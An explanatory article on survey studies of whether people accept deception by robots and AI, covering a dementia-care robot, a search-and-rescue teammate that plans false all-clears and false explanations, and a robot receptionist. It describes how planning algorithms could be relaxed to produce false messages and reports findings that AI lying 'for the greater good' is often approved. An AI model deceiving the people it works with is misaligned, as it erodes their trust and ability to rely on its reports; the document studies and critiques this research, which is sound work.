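# How researchers use hypothetical scenarios to study whether people accept deception by AI

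## What a scenario study of AI deception is

A scenario study of AI deception is a survey in which people read a short story about a robot or an AI system that deceives someone, and then judge what it did. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (Rosero, Dula and colleagues, 2024) includes a story about Maria, an elderly woman with late-stage Alzheimer's disease, and the robot that does her chores and monitors her mood and vital signs. One day Maria asks the robot when her husband Steven will be home, and it tells her that he will be home soon. Steven died about three years ago, but Maria's illness keeps her from remembering this. Reminding her may bring back the pain, and if the robot ignores the question, she will probably ask again.

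The participants then answered the question "To what extent do you approve or disapprove of the robot's behavior?" by moving a slider between −100 (disapprove) and +100 (approve), with 0 as neutral. Maria and the robot are fictional. Psychologists often call this kind of story a vignette, and the whole exercise is also called a thought-experiment study. Researchers collect judgements of an imagined case, and learn most by changing something in the story and seeing how the judgements shift.

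### Deception, lies and misleading truths

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of deceiving people as intentionally causing them to hold a belief that the deceiver knows or thinks is false. This can be done by any means, including without words. For example, someone might pack a bag in plain view so that a thief will wrongly think the house is about to be empty. If the thief sees through the attempt, no deception has taken place.

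Unlike deception in general, a lie requires a statement, but it doesn't have to succeed. On the usual definition, a person lies by telling someone else something they believe to be false, intending that person to believe it. A girl who tells a friend she got no homework today, knowing that she did, has lied even if the friend doesn't believe her.

A true statement can also deceive. Suppose John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him last night. If John concludes that she hasn't seen Valentino, she has deceived him, though most philosophers would not call her answer a lie.

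Prosocial deception is deception meant to benefit the person deceived, or a group. In *Lying is sometimes ethical, but honesty is the best policy*, Jensen, Levine and colleagues give the example of doctors who offer false hope to spare dying patients distress. White lies, such as praising an ugly dress, are a minor form of prosocial deception.

Philosophers dispute nearly every clause of these definitions, and the dispute over intention matters especially for machines. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) hold that a person who believes a social robot cares about them is being deceived even if nobody intended that belief. Other writers hold that deception requires intention. Lying, on the usual definition, requires a speaker who thinks the statement is false. Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, counts speakers as insincere if they merely do not believe the statement to be true, which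 leaves some room for a speaker with no view on the matter. Researchers mostly avoid the problem by stipulating the machine's mental state in the scenario. Maria's robot "knows" that Steven is dead because the researchers wrote the story that way, and participants who doubt that a robot can know anything cannot express that doubt on the slider.

### The parts of a study

Participants have only the story to judge from, so its author has to specify what information the machine has, who benefits from the deception and what the downside of honesty would be. Rosero and colleagues tested their stories on 405 people before the main study. During that study, they showed the text one paragraph at a time and did not show the questions until 30 to 45 seconds had passed.

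The reader also has a role in the story. In Maria's story, the reader is an onlooker. Sarkadi, Mei and Awad (2023), in *Should My Agent Lie for Me?*, varied their workplace stories so that some participants stood to gain from the deception, some were its targets, and others watched one stranger deceive another. Cruz, Chen and colleagues, in *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, asked people how one should act towards a learner who is struggling with a task, which puts the reader in a position close to the deceiver's.

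Each version of a story or question is a condition. Sarkadi and colleagues combined two kinds of deceiver, a human and an AI, with their three roles for the participant to make six conditions. Each participant saw only one, which makes the design between-subjects. In a within-subjects design, each participant sees several conditions. Everyone who took one of Cruz and colleagues' surveys, for example, judged four situations in random order. A within-subjects design needs fewer people, but participants can notice what the researchers are varying and may adjust their answers to look consistent.

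In a between-subjects study, researchers randomly assign each participant to one version of the story. This spreads people who dislike robots, or who never tell lies, roughly evenly across the conditions, so a difference in the answers can be attributed to the difference between the stories. That inference fails if the stories also differ in a second way, which is called a confound. Cruz and colleagues note that both of their low-risk scenarios contain the word "game" and neither of their high-risk ones does, so people might be reacting to the word and not to the risk.

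A human baseline is a condition in which a person does what the machine does in the other conditions. It matters because people also accept many lies from each other. Jensen and colleagues cite earlier research in which 66.7% of participants thought lying was more moral than telling the truth when the truth would cause immediate harm and do no good later. Dementia is one of the circumstances in which people tend to judge this way. Readers who approve of Maria's robot might well approve of a nurse who gave the same answer, so their approval may have little to do with robots. Rosero and colleagues cannot tell, because their study had no human baseline. Sarkadi and colleagues included one, as did Cruz and colleagues. However, Cruz and colleagues ran the human version as a separate survey in January 2023 and the robot versions in February, with different people each time, so participants were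 not randomly assigned to read about a human or a robot.

Answer scales vary. Besides the approval slider, Rosero and colleagues used a choice of yes, no or not sure, and a second slider from 0 to 100 for how deceptive the robot was. Sarkadi and colleagues used scales from 0 to 10. Cruz and colleagues asked for a yes or no, then had participants rate their confidence in that answer on a five-point agreement scale, or Likert scale, which is a set of ordered answers. The confidence rating is useful because it distinguishes hesitant answers from confident ones, which a yes or no alone would count equally.

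Most participants come from online platforms that pay them a small sum, and some click through without reading. Researchers use attention checks to catch them. Rosero and colleagues, for example, required people to name the day before Wednesday and leave a text box empty as instructed before they could enter the study. Only 424 of the 810 people Sarkadi and colleagues recruited passed the checks and finished. Removing careless answers improves the data, but if one condition loses more people than another, the groups may no longer be alike.

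Finally, participants answer an open question in their own words. Rosero and colleagues asked "How would you justify what the robot did?", which suggests that a justification exists. Researchers then sort the replies into themes by hand, which takes judgement. Cruz and colleagues' two analysts put about a quarter of the replies into different categories before they discussed their differences. All three teams also preregistered their hypotheses, meaning they put them on public record in advance so that they could not quietly change them to fit the results.

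### Reading the numbers

An experiment in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) can help explain the statistics because it has the same basic design, though it did not study deception. Researchers asked 302 people how much they preferred an AI in one of two roles. The mean (average) preference for AI was 46.89 among the 153 people who considered a moral compliance role and 34.47 among the 149 who considered a moral decision-making role.

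The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around the mean. It was 38.38 in one group and 34.85 in the other, about three times the gap between the two means. Many people in the group with the lower mean must therefore have liked AI more than many people in the other group did. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives an effect size of about a third, which lies between the conventional values for a small effect (0.2) and a medium one (0.5).

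The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the two roles made no difference. After adjusting for people's earlier attitudes to AI, it was below 0.002. Researchers commonly call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, but a significant effect can still be too small to matter. A 95% confidence interval is more informative. It is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For this gap of 12.4 points, it runs from about 4 to about 21.

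A researcher who runs many tests will eventually get a significant result by chance. Cruz and colleagues guarded against this by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests on the same answers, so with three tests p had to fall below 0.017. A study can also miss a real effect. Statistical power is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size, and readers need to know it before they take "no significant difference" to mean "no difference". Sarkadi and colleagues put the power of their analysis at 0.99 for a small effect.

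### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Someone who says that Maria's robot "did nothing wrong" might mean that it did not deceive her, or that it deceived her but was right to do so. Researchers have to ask about these separately. When Rosero and colleagues asked both questions, more than half of the participants called the robot's answer deceptive, but on average they approved of it.

Researchers can also study blame, which is a separate question because a machine has makers and owners. Sarkadi and colleagues told participants to suppose that the deception had been discovered, and asked them to assign responsibility to the deceiver, to whoever benefited and, where the deceiver was an AI, to its developers. They also asked separately how permissible the machine's behaviour was and how permissible it was for a person to use such a machine. Someone could believe that an advertising system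 does what it was built to do and still disapprove of the firm that runs it.

People who approve of a machine's deception may still not trust the machine or want one. Sarkadi and colleagues point to evidence that prosocial lies raise trust in the liar's good will but lower trust in the liar's integrity. For example, a patient's family might think a robot that lies out of kindness means well, but no longer believe what it tells them about the patient's medication. Sarkadi and colleagues therefore included separate survey items for trust in the machine and willingness to acquire its services.

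### Why researchers use imagined cases

The most pressing reason to use hypothetical scenarios is ethical. To find out directly how people react when a robot deceives someone with dementia, a researcher would have to build the robot and have it deceive such a person. Cruz and colleagues note that real versions of such dilemmas could harm people physically or emotionally, and that university review boards would be unlikely to approve them. In one of their scenarios, a swimming teacher falsely promises to catch a child who jumps into deep water. They made videos for their other robot scenarios but not for that one, because they did not want to endanger a child even for a staged scene.

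Scenarios also let researchers study machines that do not exist yet. Sarkadi and colleagues were interested in AI systems that would hold jobs such as lawyer or government spokesperson and deceive on their own initiative, and a story can describe one in a paragraph. Researchers can replace the machine with a human by changing a few words and leaving the rest of the story alone. That degree of control is hard to get with a physical robot, which may stall or mispronounce a word. Scenario studies are also cheap, and paying the 424 people in Sarkadi and colleagues' final sample $1.20 each cost about $500.

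Researchers give up realism when they use scenarios. A participant who approves of the lie to Maria is not her daughter and has not heard her ask the question for the fifth time that afternoon. External validity is how far a result carries over to other people, other situations and real behaviour. Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that the external validity of their results is limited, and they confine their conclusions to the hypothetical scenarios as they worded them. They also say that they know of no alternative that is both more realistic and safe for the participants.

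### From the trolley problem to deceiving robots

Philosophers used imagined cases long before anyone put them in a survey. The best known is the trolley problem, which goes back to a 1967 paper by Philippa Foot. In it, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Psychologists took up such dilemmas because people don't already have a settled opinion about them, as they do about abortion, and because small changes in the story change people's judgments, which gives a clue to what those judgments depend on.

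In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) applied the method to machines. Visitors to their website saw a self-driving car with failed brakes and chose which of two groups it should spare, thirteen times in a session. The accidents varied along nine factors, including age, the number of lives at stake and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The site gathered 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Because many factors varied at once, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one averaged over the others. For instance, being young rather than old raised a character's chance of being spared by 49 percentage points.

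They also argued for asking the public at all. Even if ethicists agreed on how such cars should behave, they wrote, the agreement would be useless if citizens rejected it and refused to buy the cars. German guidelines from 2017 forbid any distinction by age. Awad and colleagues did not conclude that governments must follow the public's preferences, only that policymakers who forbid such distinctions should be ready to explain their choice. Awad later co-wrote the study of deceptive AI in the workplace with Sarkadi and Mei.

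By then roboticists and computer scientists had been worrying about deception for some time. In *Why Computers Will (Necessarily) Deceive Us and Each Other*, an argument later published as *Artificial liars* (2000), Castelfranchi predicted that software would deceive people for their own good as well as for gain. A personal assistant might mislead its user to protect the user's interests from short-term preferences, much as a doctor says little about side effects to avoid discouraging a patient. Castelfranchi asked whether trusting relations with such machines would be morally acceptable, but left the question open.

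A decade later, Wagner and Arkin (2011) gave a working example in *Acting Deceptively*, in which one small wheeled robot hid from another. The hider learned which coloured markers it tended to knock over on the way to each of three hiding places. It then drove towards one place, knocked over the markers on that route, and turned off to hide somewhere else. The trick worked in 15 of 20 trials and failed in the other five because the hider mishandled the markers.

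Georgia Tech's *Researchers Give Robots the Capability for Deceptive Behavior* explained in 2010 that the robot's algorithm required only two conditions to treat deception as warranted: the two parties were in conflict, and the deceiver stood to benefit. Wagner and Arkin called for experiments to compare the algorithm's choices with the judgements of a random sample of people, and both later helped to run the surveys in *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*. Wagner and Arkin's working definition of deception, a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator, fits a robot hiding from an enemy soldier far better than it fits Maria's robot, which gains nothing from its lie. But they also had kinder uses in mind, such as a search-and-rescue robot that deceives a panicking victim to calm them or win their cooperation.

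## A search-and-rescue teammate who misleads for the good of the team

Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, also set their study in search and rescue, but the target of the deception is a fellow rescuer rather than a panicking victim. They paid 147 people $1 each to take part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks. Participants imagined two teammates who have to search every location on one floor of a building for victims after an earthquake. They saw a floor plan with each teammate's starting point and read about three situations in which one teammate could mislead the other to make the team more effective.

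The study had three groups. In the first, the human baseline, 49 people imagined misleading a human teammate. In the second, 50 people judged a robot that misleads its human teammate. In the third, 48 people imagined misleading a robot. Chakraborti and Kambhampati do not say whether they assigned people to the groups at random. Everyone rated their agreement with the same seven statements on a five-point scale, so the design is between-subjects for the kind of teammate and within-subjects for the situations.

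Both researchers worked on automated planning at Arizona State University, and the three situations came from algorithms that Chakraborti had developed as a student to help robots explain their decisions and cooperate with people. With slight changes, the same algorithms could make a robot mislead people, even without a malicious goal. If the robot pursues the team's aim and knows more than its human teammate, a false message may be the most efficient way to achieve that aim.

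### A false all-clear

In the first situation, the participant doesn't know where the teammate is heading. The participant can falsely announce that a certain area has already been searched and is clear, to push the teammate towards the right of the floor plan and concentrate on the upper half themselves. That way, the two don't have to negotiate over a limited communication link.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati call this belief shaping. A conventional planning program keeps a description of the world and works out how each possible action would change it. In *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming* (2017), Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues proposed that a robot teammate's description should also include what the human believes, wants and intends. The robot can then plan a message as it would any other action, by working out how it would change the human's beliefs. In one benign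 example, a robot works out that its teammate needs a medical kit and doesn't know where to find one, so it leaves its own kit in the hallway the teammate will use and tells them. A robot that can predict how a true message will change a person's route can also predict the effect of a false one.

Two problems with the story may have affected the answers. Participants could not choose an honest request such as "Please take the right side", which would be about as short as the lie. Telling a rescuer that an unsearched area is clear is also dangerous, because nobody may look there if the liar is delayed or hurt. Some people who rejected the lie may have been thinking of the victims rather than honesty.

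### A false explanation that is shorter than the true one

In the second situation, the teammate asks about the participant's plan and is puzzled by the roundabout route. The original map shows a direct route through a door on the left, but rubble now blocks that route. Mentioning only one pile of rubble would not justify the detour, so the participant would have to report them all. The participant could explain the detour more quickly by falsely saying that the door itself is blocked.

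The method behind this is called model reconciliation. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats an explanation as a set of corrections to what a person believes about a task. The paper illustrates this with a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Someone who doesn't know this will see the tucking as a wasted step. The robot can explain its plan with a single correction, telling the person that moving requires a tucked arm.

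A model is a list of facts about the starting situation, the goal, and each action's requirements, effects and cost. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, and C\*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan in M. The robot chooses a plan π that has the lowest cost in its own model R, so C(π, R) = C\*(R). In the human's model H, another plan has a lower cost, so C(π, H) > C\*(H). A complete explanation is a set of changes that turns H into a model H′ in which C(π, H′) = C\*(H′), so the person can no longer think of a better plan. The program starts from H, tries changes, and looks for the smallest set that works.

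In the original method, the program may add only facts that the robot's model contains and remove only facts that it lacks. Chakraborti and Kambhampati point out that without this constraint, the program could find a shorter explanation that is false according to the robot's model. In the rescue story, one false fact about the door replaces several true ones about rubble. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) gives a domestic example of the same technique, a personal assistant that tells its user white lies to make them eat healthily.

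A lie saves the listener time, but it isn't easier for the machine to produce. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) note in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* that a program free to make any change has far more possibilities to search through than one restricted to the truth. They also suggest that even the shortest true explanation could count as lying by omission, since it may leave a person's other mistakes uncorrected. For example, the Fetch robot's user still doesn't know that the torso has to come down, though this doesn't harm the plan because tucking the arm lowers the torso anyway.

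Participants also judged another explanation for the detour, that the left and right blocks are not connected in the upper part of the map. This is true, but the planner did not reason in those terms when it chose the route. Any false impression the explanation might give is therefore about how the decision was made.

### A blocked path

The third manoeuvre requires no message. The participant needs to get into the left block but has no key to the door. If they obstruct the teammate's path on the right, the teammate will have to use that door, and the participant can get in then. The teammate ends up with a worse route and doesn't know why.

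Chakraborti and Kambhampati call this stigmergy, which means coordinating with others by changing the surroundings instead of talking to them. It grew out of earlier work in which a robot arranged things to help a teammate who was not expecting help. In the rescue story, the change makes things harder for the teammate, so the ethics are rather different. Whether this is deception depends on what the teammate believes. They have been deceived if they conclude that the earthquake blocked the path, just as the packed bag deceived the thief without a word. But if they only find an obstacle and walk round it, the participant has manipulated them without necessarily giving them a false belief.

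### What the participants answered

After each situation, participants considered a statement such as "It is fine to provide this untrue information since it achieves greater teaming performance." They were then asked whether the behaviour was "still fine" if someone would replay their actions at the end, so that the teammate would probably find out. An extra statement about the true explanation brought the number of statements to seven.

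| Situation | What participants judged | Reported answers |
|---|---|---|
| False all-clear | The lie | Two camps of similar size in all three groups |
| False all-clear | The lie, if the teammate will probably find out | Little change |
| False explanation | The lie | Mostly agreement; about 60% positive when the target is a robot |
| False explanation | The lie, if the teammate will probably find out | Positive sentiment disappears, except when the target is a robot |
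| True explanation that the planner did not use | The explanation | With a human teammate, more than half positive and 15% opposed; support about 10 points higher for a robot explainer and 20 points higher for a robot listener |
| Blocked path | The manoeuvre | Mixed between humans; more support for a robot deceiver; 60% positive when the target is a robot |
| Blocked path | The manoeuvre, if the teammate will probably find out | Less support, but the same order of groups |

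Chakraborti and Kambhampati draw four main conclusions. Most people are either clearly for or clearly against misleading a teammate. They judge human and robot deceivers almost identically. They are more willing to accept deception when the target is a robot, by about 10 percentage points across all the statements. They are less accepting when they expect the target to find out, unless the target is a robot.

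Chakraborti and Kambhampati write that participants were open to deception "especially" with a robotic teammate, by which they mean people deceiving robots. The group that judged a robot deceiving a person was no more favourable overall than the group that judged deception between humans. Participants' greater acceptance of lying to robots may not reveal much about their views on honesty either. The two researchers suggest that people gave the robot's losses less weight than the human's gains, and note that a robot doesn't have to feel sad about being lied to. Someone might also think that a robot has no beliefs, so sending it a false all-clear is more like typing a wrong number into a machine to make it turn left. But in the teamwork example that Chakraborti and colleagues describe, robots and humans constantly exchange information about areas and equipment, so a lie told to a robot could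 soon mislead a person.

The paper reported only that a majority were "more or less positive or neutral" to most of the behaviours. ASU News' *When is it OK for AI to lie?* (2019) left out the neutral answers when it summed up the findings as "public perception is positive toward AI lying for the greater good." The median answer for the false all-clear was neutral, so it is equally true that a majority were negative or neutral about it.

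Another problem is that the overall figures seem to cover all seven statements, including the one about the true explanation, which involved no false information. That statement was the most popular with a human teammate, and it showed one of the largest gaps between human and robot targets. A 20-point gap on one of seven statements would by itself account for about 3 points of the 10-point overall difference.

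### What groups of fifty can show

Chakraborti and Kambhampati report no significance tests or confidence intervals, but readers can roughly estimate the uncertainty from the group sizes. For a share p in a group of n people, the standard error, or typical size of the error due to chance, is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a share of 60% in a group of 50, this is about 7 percentage points, and the margin of error is about twice that, or 14 points. So if about 60% of the third group approved of a manoeuvre, the true share among similar people could plausibly be anywhere from 46%, a minority, to 74%.

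Comparisons between groups are even less certain, because both groups' figures have sampling error. The standard error of a difference between two groups of 50 is about 10 points, so a gap of 10 points or more would appear about a third of the time even if the groups did not differ. The 20-point gap on the true explanation is stronger evidence of a difference, with a p-value of about 0.04. But each statement involves three comparisons between pairs of groups, and 0.04 is above the threshold of 0.017 that Cruz and colleagues set for three tests.

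The 10-point difference over all the statements together is harder to judge. Each group gave about 340 answers, but each person gave seven of them. If every answer had come from a different person, the difference would be about 2.6 standard errors, which is fairly convincing. But someone who objects to lying on principle will disagree repeatedly, and their seven answers are weaker evidence than answers from seven people. If everyone gave the same answer to all seven statements, the difference would be only one standard error. With a standard correction for this, the difference is significant only if the average correlation between one person's answers is below about 0.13. The paper doesn't report that correlation, but it could easily be higher for seven similar statements about misleading the same teammate. The individual answers would be enough to settle this.

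The finding of no difference between human and robot deceivers is especially weak because the groups were small. A study with 50 people per group has about a one in six chance of detecting a real difference of 10 percentage points on a single statement. To have an 80% chance, it would need nearly 400 people per group. A study this small would therefore often find "almost identical" answers even if people held robots to a somewhat different standard.

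The comparison between the first and second groups also has a confound. People in the first group judged something they imagined doing themselves, while people in the second judged what a robot did, so the deceiver changed both from human to robot and from oneself to someone else. If people are lenient towards both themselves and robots, the two effects could cancel out and make the groups look alike. A human stranger who misleads a teammate would have been a fairer baseline. The comparison between the first and third groups avoids this problem because the participant is the deceiver in both and only the target changes. Its result, that people are more accepting of deceiving a robot than a human, is therefore more believable, though the data behind it are limited.

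The two camps probably reflect real disagreement, but it is doubtful that people felt strongly. The paper says that participants "sided strongly" for or against, but it also reports that answers about the false all-clear were concentrated on "agree" and "disagree", the moderate steps of the scale. A five-point scale also has only one neutral step, so anyone who leans slightly either way has to pick a side.

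The following year, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019) published a revised version, *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, with the same participants, statements and figures, so it is best read as a second account of one study and not as a replication. Most of the changes to the results make the wording more cautious. Answers for human and robot deceivers are described as "similar" instead of "almost identical", and answers for robot targets as "much more skewed" towards approval instead of "significantly more skewed". The word "strongly" is gone from the sentence about taking sides, although it remains in the conclusion. A copy of the revised paper on the conference's website still has "almost identical" and "significantly", so these changes came late. They are an improvement, since "significantly" suggests a test that neither version reports, but the revision still says that answers about the false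 all-clear "did not vary significantly" between the groups.

The 2019 version also adds a sentence to the first situation, stating that the correct information could be sent but the lie may be shorter. The figures are unchanged, so participants had presumably answered before the sentence was written. The addition matters because many people would judge a lie more harshly if they knew the truth was available.

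### How the statements were worded

A larger sample would make the percentages more precise, but would not correct for the wording. Survey researchers have known for decades that some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, which is called agreement bias or acquiescence. Schuman and Presser reported a classic demonstration in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). About 60% of Americans they asked agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, but about 57% of a comparable group agreed with the opposite statement, that social conditions were more to blame. In a 2010 review of research on questionnaire design, Krosnick and Presser put the average size of the effect at about 10 percentage points.

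All seven statements in the rescue study describe the behaviour as fine. A 10-point bias toward agreeing would be enough to turn an even split into 60% approval. This should matter little for comparisons between the three groups, because they all read the same wording and the bias would raise their agreement by a similar amount. But it would fully affect the claim that the public approves of such lies, because that claim depends on the level of agreement.

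The statements are also leading. Each includes a reason to agree, such as "since it achieves greater teaming performance", but only the statement about the true explanation also includes a reason to disagree, which is that the information played no part in the planning. Schuman and Presser found that adding a counterargument to a question could shift people's answers towards that side. A statement about one of the lies would probably have had less support if it had continued "even though your teammate has trusted you to report accurately". The stories also encourage agreement, because participants read in all three that communication is often limited in these situations, which makes the dishonest option look like a practical necessity.

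The scenario also presents the lie's benefit as a fact, so participants did not have to consider whether it would really help. If someone doubted that it would, the scale gave them no way to separate that doubt from a moral objection. Sreedharan and colleagues accurately say that people seem open to such deception when it is guaranteed to benefit the team. They explain that there is rarely a guarantee, because the robot may have a faulty sensor, the situation may have changed, or the robot may have overlooked something. They add that people may be much more critical of a robot whose lie goes wrong than of one that made an honest mistake. The study would have been closer to real life if participants had been told that the lie would probably save ten minutes but might send a rescuer away from a victim.

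The statement about the blocked path has a more basic fault. Its wording is about whether it is fine "to provide this untrue information", but nobody in that situation provides any information. The wording is the same in both versions of the paper. Perhaps the researchers copied the sentence from the first situation by mistake, either in the survey or only in the paper. If participants did see it, some may have answered about the obstacle, others about an imagined lie, and others may have been confused. That possibility makes the 60% approval for doing this to a robot hard to interpret, even apart from the margin of error.

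Researchers could easily ask the question more neutrally. Rosero and colleagues, for instance, used a slider for Maria's robot that offered approval and disapproval as equal options, and they let participants think of their own reasons.

### Expecting to be found out

The question about discovery tests whether people care about more than the mission's success. Since the replay happens after the search, it can't affect the team's performance during it. Someone who approved of a lie only because it helped on this mission would have no reason to change their mind. If approval falls, people must be considering something else, such as the teammate's feelings, their own reputation, or how well the two will work together next time.

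Approval of the false explanation disappeared in the second group as well as the first, even though people in the second group were judging a robot's lie and had no embarrassment of their own to fear. Approval didn't disappear when the target was a robot, which presumably takes no offence. This pattern fits a concern for the person who discovers the lie, or for that person's trust in the team. This is only a suggestion, since the groups are small and the survey did not ask people why they had changed their answers.

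Discovery made little difference to answers about the false all-clear, even though that is the most straightforward lie of the three. The paper omits this exception when it concludes that the public is "loath to suspend normative behavior" if the deception would be discovered. The wording of the statements may also have influenced the answers. Participants read nearly the same statement twice in a row with one new fact in between, and could easily guess that the new fact was supposed to matter. "Still fine" also assumes that the lie was fine to begin with, which is awkward for anyone who had just disagreed. But if the repetition were the whole explanation, answers about the false all-clear should have changed too.

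In 2018, Chakraborti and Kambhampati proposed a follow-up that would raise the stakes, for example by stating how many lives a lie would save. By 2019, they were more concerned with the long-term effects of deception. After comparing robots with doctors who deceive their patients, they warned that trust is likely to erode as deception becomes common knowledge. They wrote that this "does not bode well" for lying for the greater good, because most machines will work with the same people for a long time, and they suggested using game theory to model how trust changes over repeated interactions. Their participants judged only a single mission. A real rescue team that watched the replay would go on more missions, and its members might feel the need to recheck areas that a teammate had reported clear.

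## A hotel receptionist who tells a guest that the manager is out

The rescue study assumed that a robot can mislead someone. Some participants may have doubted this and thought that a robot with a false explanation had only produced a wrong sentence. Kneer, a philosopher then at the University of Zurich, tested the assumption in *Can a Robot Lie?* (2021) with a story about a hotel receptionist who tries to mislead a guest. Some participants read that the receptionist was human and others that it was a robot, and all of them said whether the receptionist lied, deceived the guest and deserved blame.

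### Three criteria for a lie

Kneer starts from three criteria that philosophers and linguists often treat as central to lying. The usual definition includes two of them, untruthfulness (the speaker believes the statement is false) and the intention to deceive. The third is falsity (the statement is false). Coleman and Kay tested all three in 1981, using eight conditions to cover every combination. Untruthfulness best predicted whether people called something a lie, and falsity was the worst predictor. When a speaker tried to deceive someone with a statement they believed was false but was actually true, 70% of participants still called it lying. Most later experiments with English-speaking adults had similar results, though at least one supports the view that a lie has to be false.

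Bald-faced lies have led to a dispute over whether lying requires an intention to deceive. In one example, Sally, who is married, leaves the office party with her lover Sue and announces that she is going home and will drop Sue off on the way. Everyone at the office knows about the affair, so she can't fool anyone. Most people call this a lie, but they also say that Sally intends to deceive, so lying and intending to deceive seem to go together in ordinary usage.

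A robot can say something false. The other two criteria, belief and intention, are harder to meet because they seem to require a mind. Kneer argues that a machine can store information and classify a statement as true or false, which might function as a belief. An intention also needs something like a desire, and a machine's goal might serve as one. The experiment tested whether ordinary people think of robots this way, regardless of whether machines really have beliefs and desires.

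### Ken at the front desk

Mary manages the Hotel Carlton in London, and Ken works at the reception desk. Ken knows that Mary does paperwork in her office on Monday afternoons and does not want to be disturbed. One Monday afternoon a guest asks to speak to the manager. Ken thinks Mary is in her office but answers, "The manager is currently not in the hotel."

In Kneer's versions of the scenario, Ken was either an experienced human employee or an advanced robot that can make its own decisions. Mary was either in her office, which made Ken's statement false, or had just gone out on an errand without Ken's knowledge, which made it true by accident. Each participant read one of the four versions.

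Kneer recruited 399 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They answered five questions: whether Ken lied, whether he intended to deceive the guest, whether he actually did, whether his statement was true or false, and how much blame he deserved on a scale from 1 to 7. The first four questions offered only two answers. The fourth was a comprehension check, and 333 participants remained after Kneer excluded anyone who got it wrong, failed an attention check, rushed, or was not a native speaker of English.

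| | Human, false statement | Robot, false statement | Human, true by accident | Robot, true by accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 98 | 92 | 69 | 74 |
| Ken lied | 92% | 92% | 75% | 64% |
| Ken intended to deceive | 83% | 85% | 97% | 78% |
| Ken actually deceived the guest | 98% | 97% | 16% | 18% |

In the text, Kneer gives the percentages for lying. Readers can calculate the other percentages and the group sizes from the regression coefficients and standard errors in the paper.

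When the statement was false, people described the human and the robot the same way. The margin of error on the difference is about 8 percentage points, so there may be a slight difference, but probably not a large one. This is better evidence of similarity than the rescue study provided, since its groups had only fifty people each. Slightly more people said that Ken lied than said that Ken intended to deceive. One of the paper's reviewers suggested that people saw an "indifferent lie", told by someone who does not much care whether the listener believes it.

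Participants also blamed the robot about as much as the human (p = 0.6). A study of this size would probably have detected a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, so any difference in blame for this lie is likely to be small. Participants blamed both less when the statement turned out to be true, which fits earlier research on moral luck, the tendency to judge people partly by outcomes they don't control. There was some reason to expect unequal blame, because Malle and colleagues had found that people thought it more wrong for a human than for a robot to sacrifice one person to save four.

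The lie was mild, however. Kneer describes it as non-beneficial, and the guest gains nothing from it, but it spares Mary an interruption. Many people would also consider it part of a receptionist's job. The result may not apply to more serious lies, such as a robot lying about a fire exit.

### True by accident

The accidentally true version separates lying from successful deceiving. Ken tries to mislead the guest in every version, but if Mary has left the building, the guest ends up with a true belief and Ken has deceived nobody. Most participants made this distinction. Of those who read about the human, 75% said that he lied and only 16% that he actually deceived the guest, so at least 59% thought that he lied without deceiving. Of those who read about the robot, at least 46% thought the same.

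This version, in which the robot's statement is true, is also the better test of how people think about machines. People might call a robot's false statement a lie just because it is wrong, as a driver might say that a fuel gauge lies. Nobody would say that of a gauge that gave the right reading. The 64% of participants who said that the robot lied when its statement was true must therefore have been judging it by what it believed or was trying to do.

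The answers for the human and the robot begin to diverge here, but the gap between 75% and 64% is not statistically significant (p = 0.125). The 95% confidence interval runs from a robot figure about 3 points higher to a human figure about 27 points higher, so the data are consistent with no difference and also with a large one. In *Can a robot lie?*, an earlier draft with the same data, Kneer (2020) called the gap "just about significant" (p = 0.038). That test treated the human figure of 75% as if it were known exactly, although it came from only 69 people. The published test is the right one to use because it allows for error in both groups.

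The difference between the human and the robot is much clearer for intention than for lying. When the statement was true, 97% of participants said that the human intended to deceive, compared with 78% for the robot (p < 0.001). Kneer thinks this probably explains the smaller difference for lying. The paper still concludes that people ascribe such intentions equally to robots and humans, which is accurate only for the false statement.

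Comparisons between the true and false versions need some caution, because exclusions were uneven. If the survey split the 399 recruits equally, the true versions lost about 57 people and the false versions about 10. The comprehension question is probably the reason, since someone who skims the last sentence will assume that Ken's statement is false, which is correct only in the false versions. The true versions therefore probably kept more attentive readers. This might explain why the share who thought the human intended to deceive rose from 83% in the false version to 97% in the true one, even though he did the same thing in both. The human and robot groups shrank by similar amounts, so comparing them is safer.

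### What the story tells its readers

Kneer concludes that, in the context explored, the ordinary concept of lying applies to artificial agents "in just the same way" as to humans. But the story, like the one about Maria's robot, stipulates the robot's mental state by saying that Ken "knows" Mary's routine and "thinks" she is in her office. This establishes untruthfulness, the criterion that mattered most in Coleman and Kay's experiment, so the study cannot show whether people would attribute such a belief to a robot if they only saw what it did.

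Participants had to infer Ken's intention, however, because the story never says that he means to deceive anyone. This was easy to infer, since Ken has a reason to keep the guest away, thinks that Mary is in, and says that she is out. Calling the robot "Ken" and "he" probably helped too. The result is best understood as showing that if people accept that a robot believes one thing and says another, most of them are willing to say that it intends to deceive and that it is lying.

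Some people object that a robot cannot deceive because it only does what it was programmed to do. People with this view could have answered "no" whatever the story said about Ken's thoughts, but only 8% of participants did so when the statement was false.

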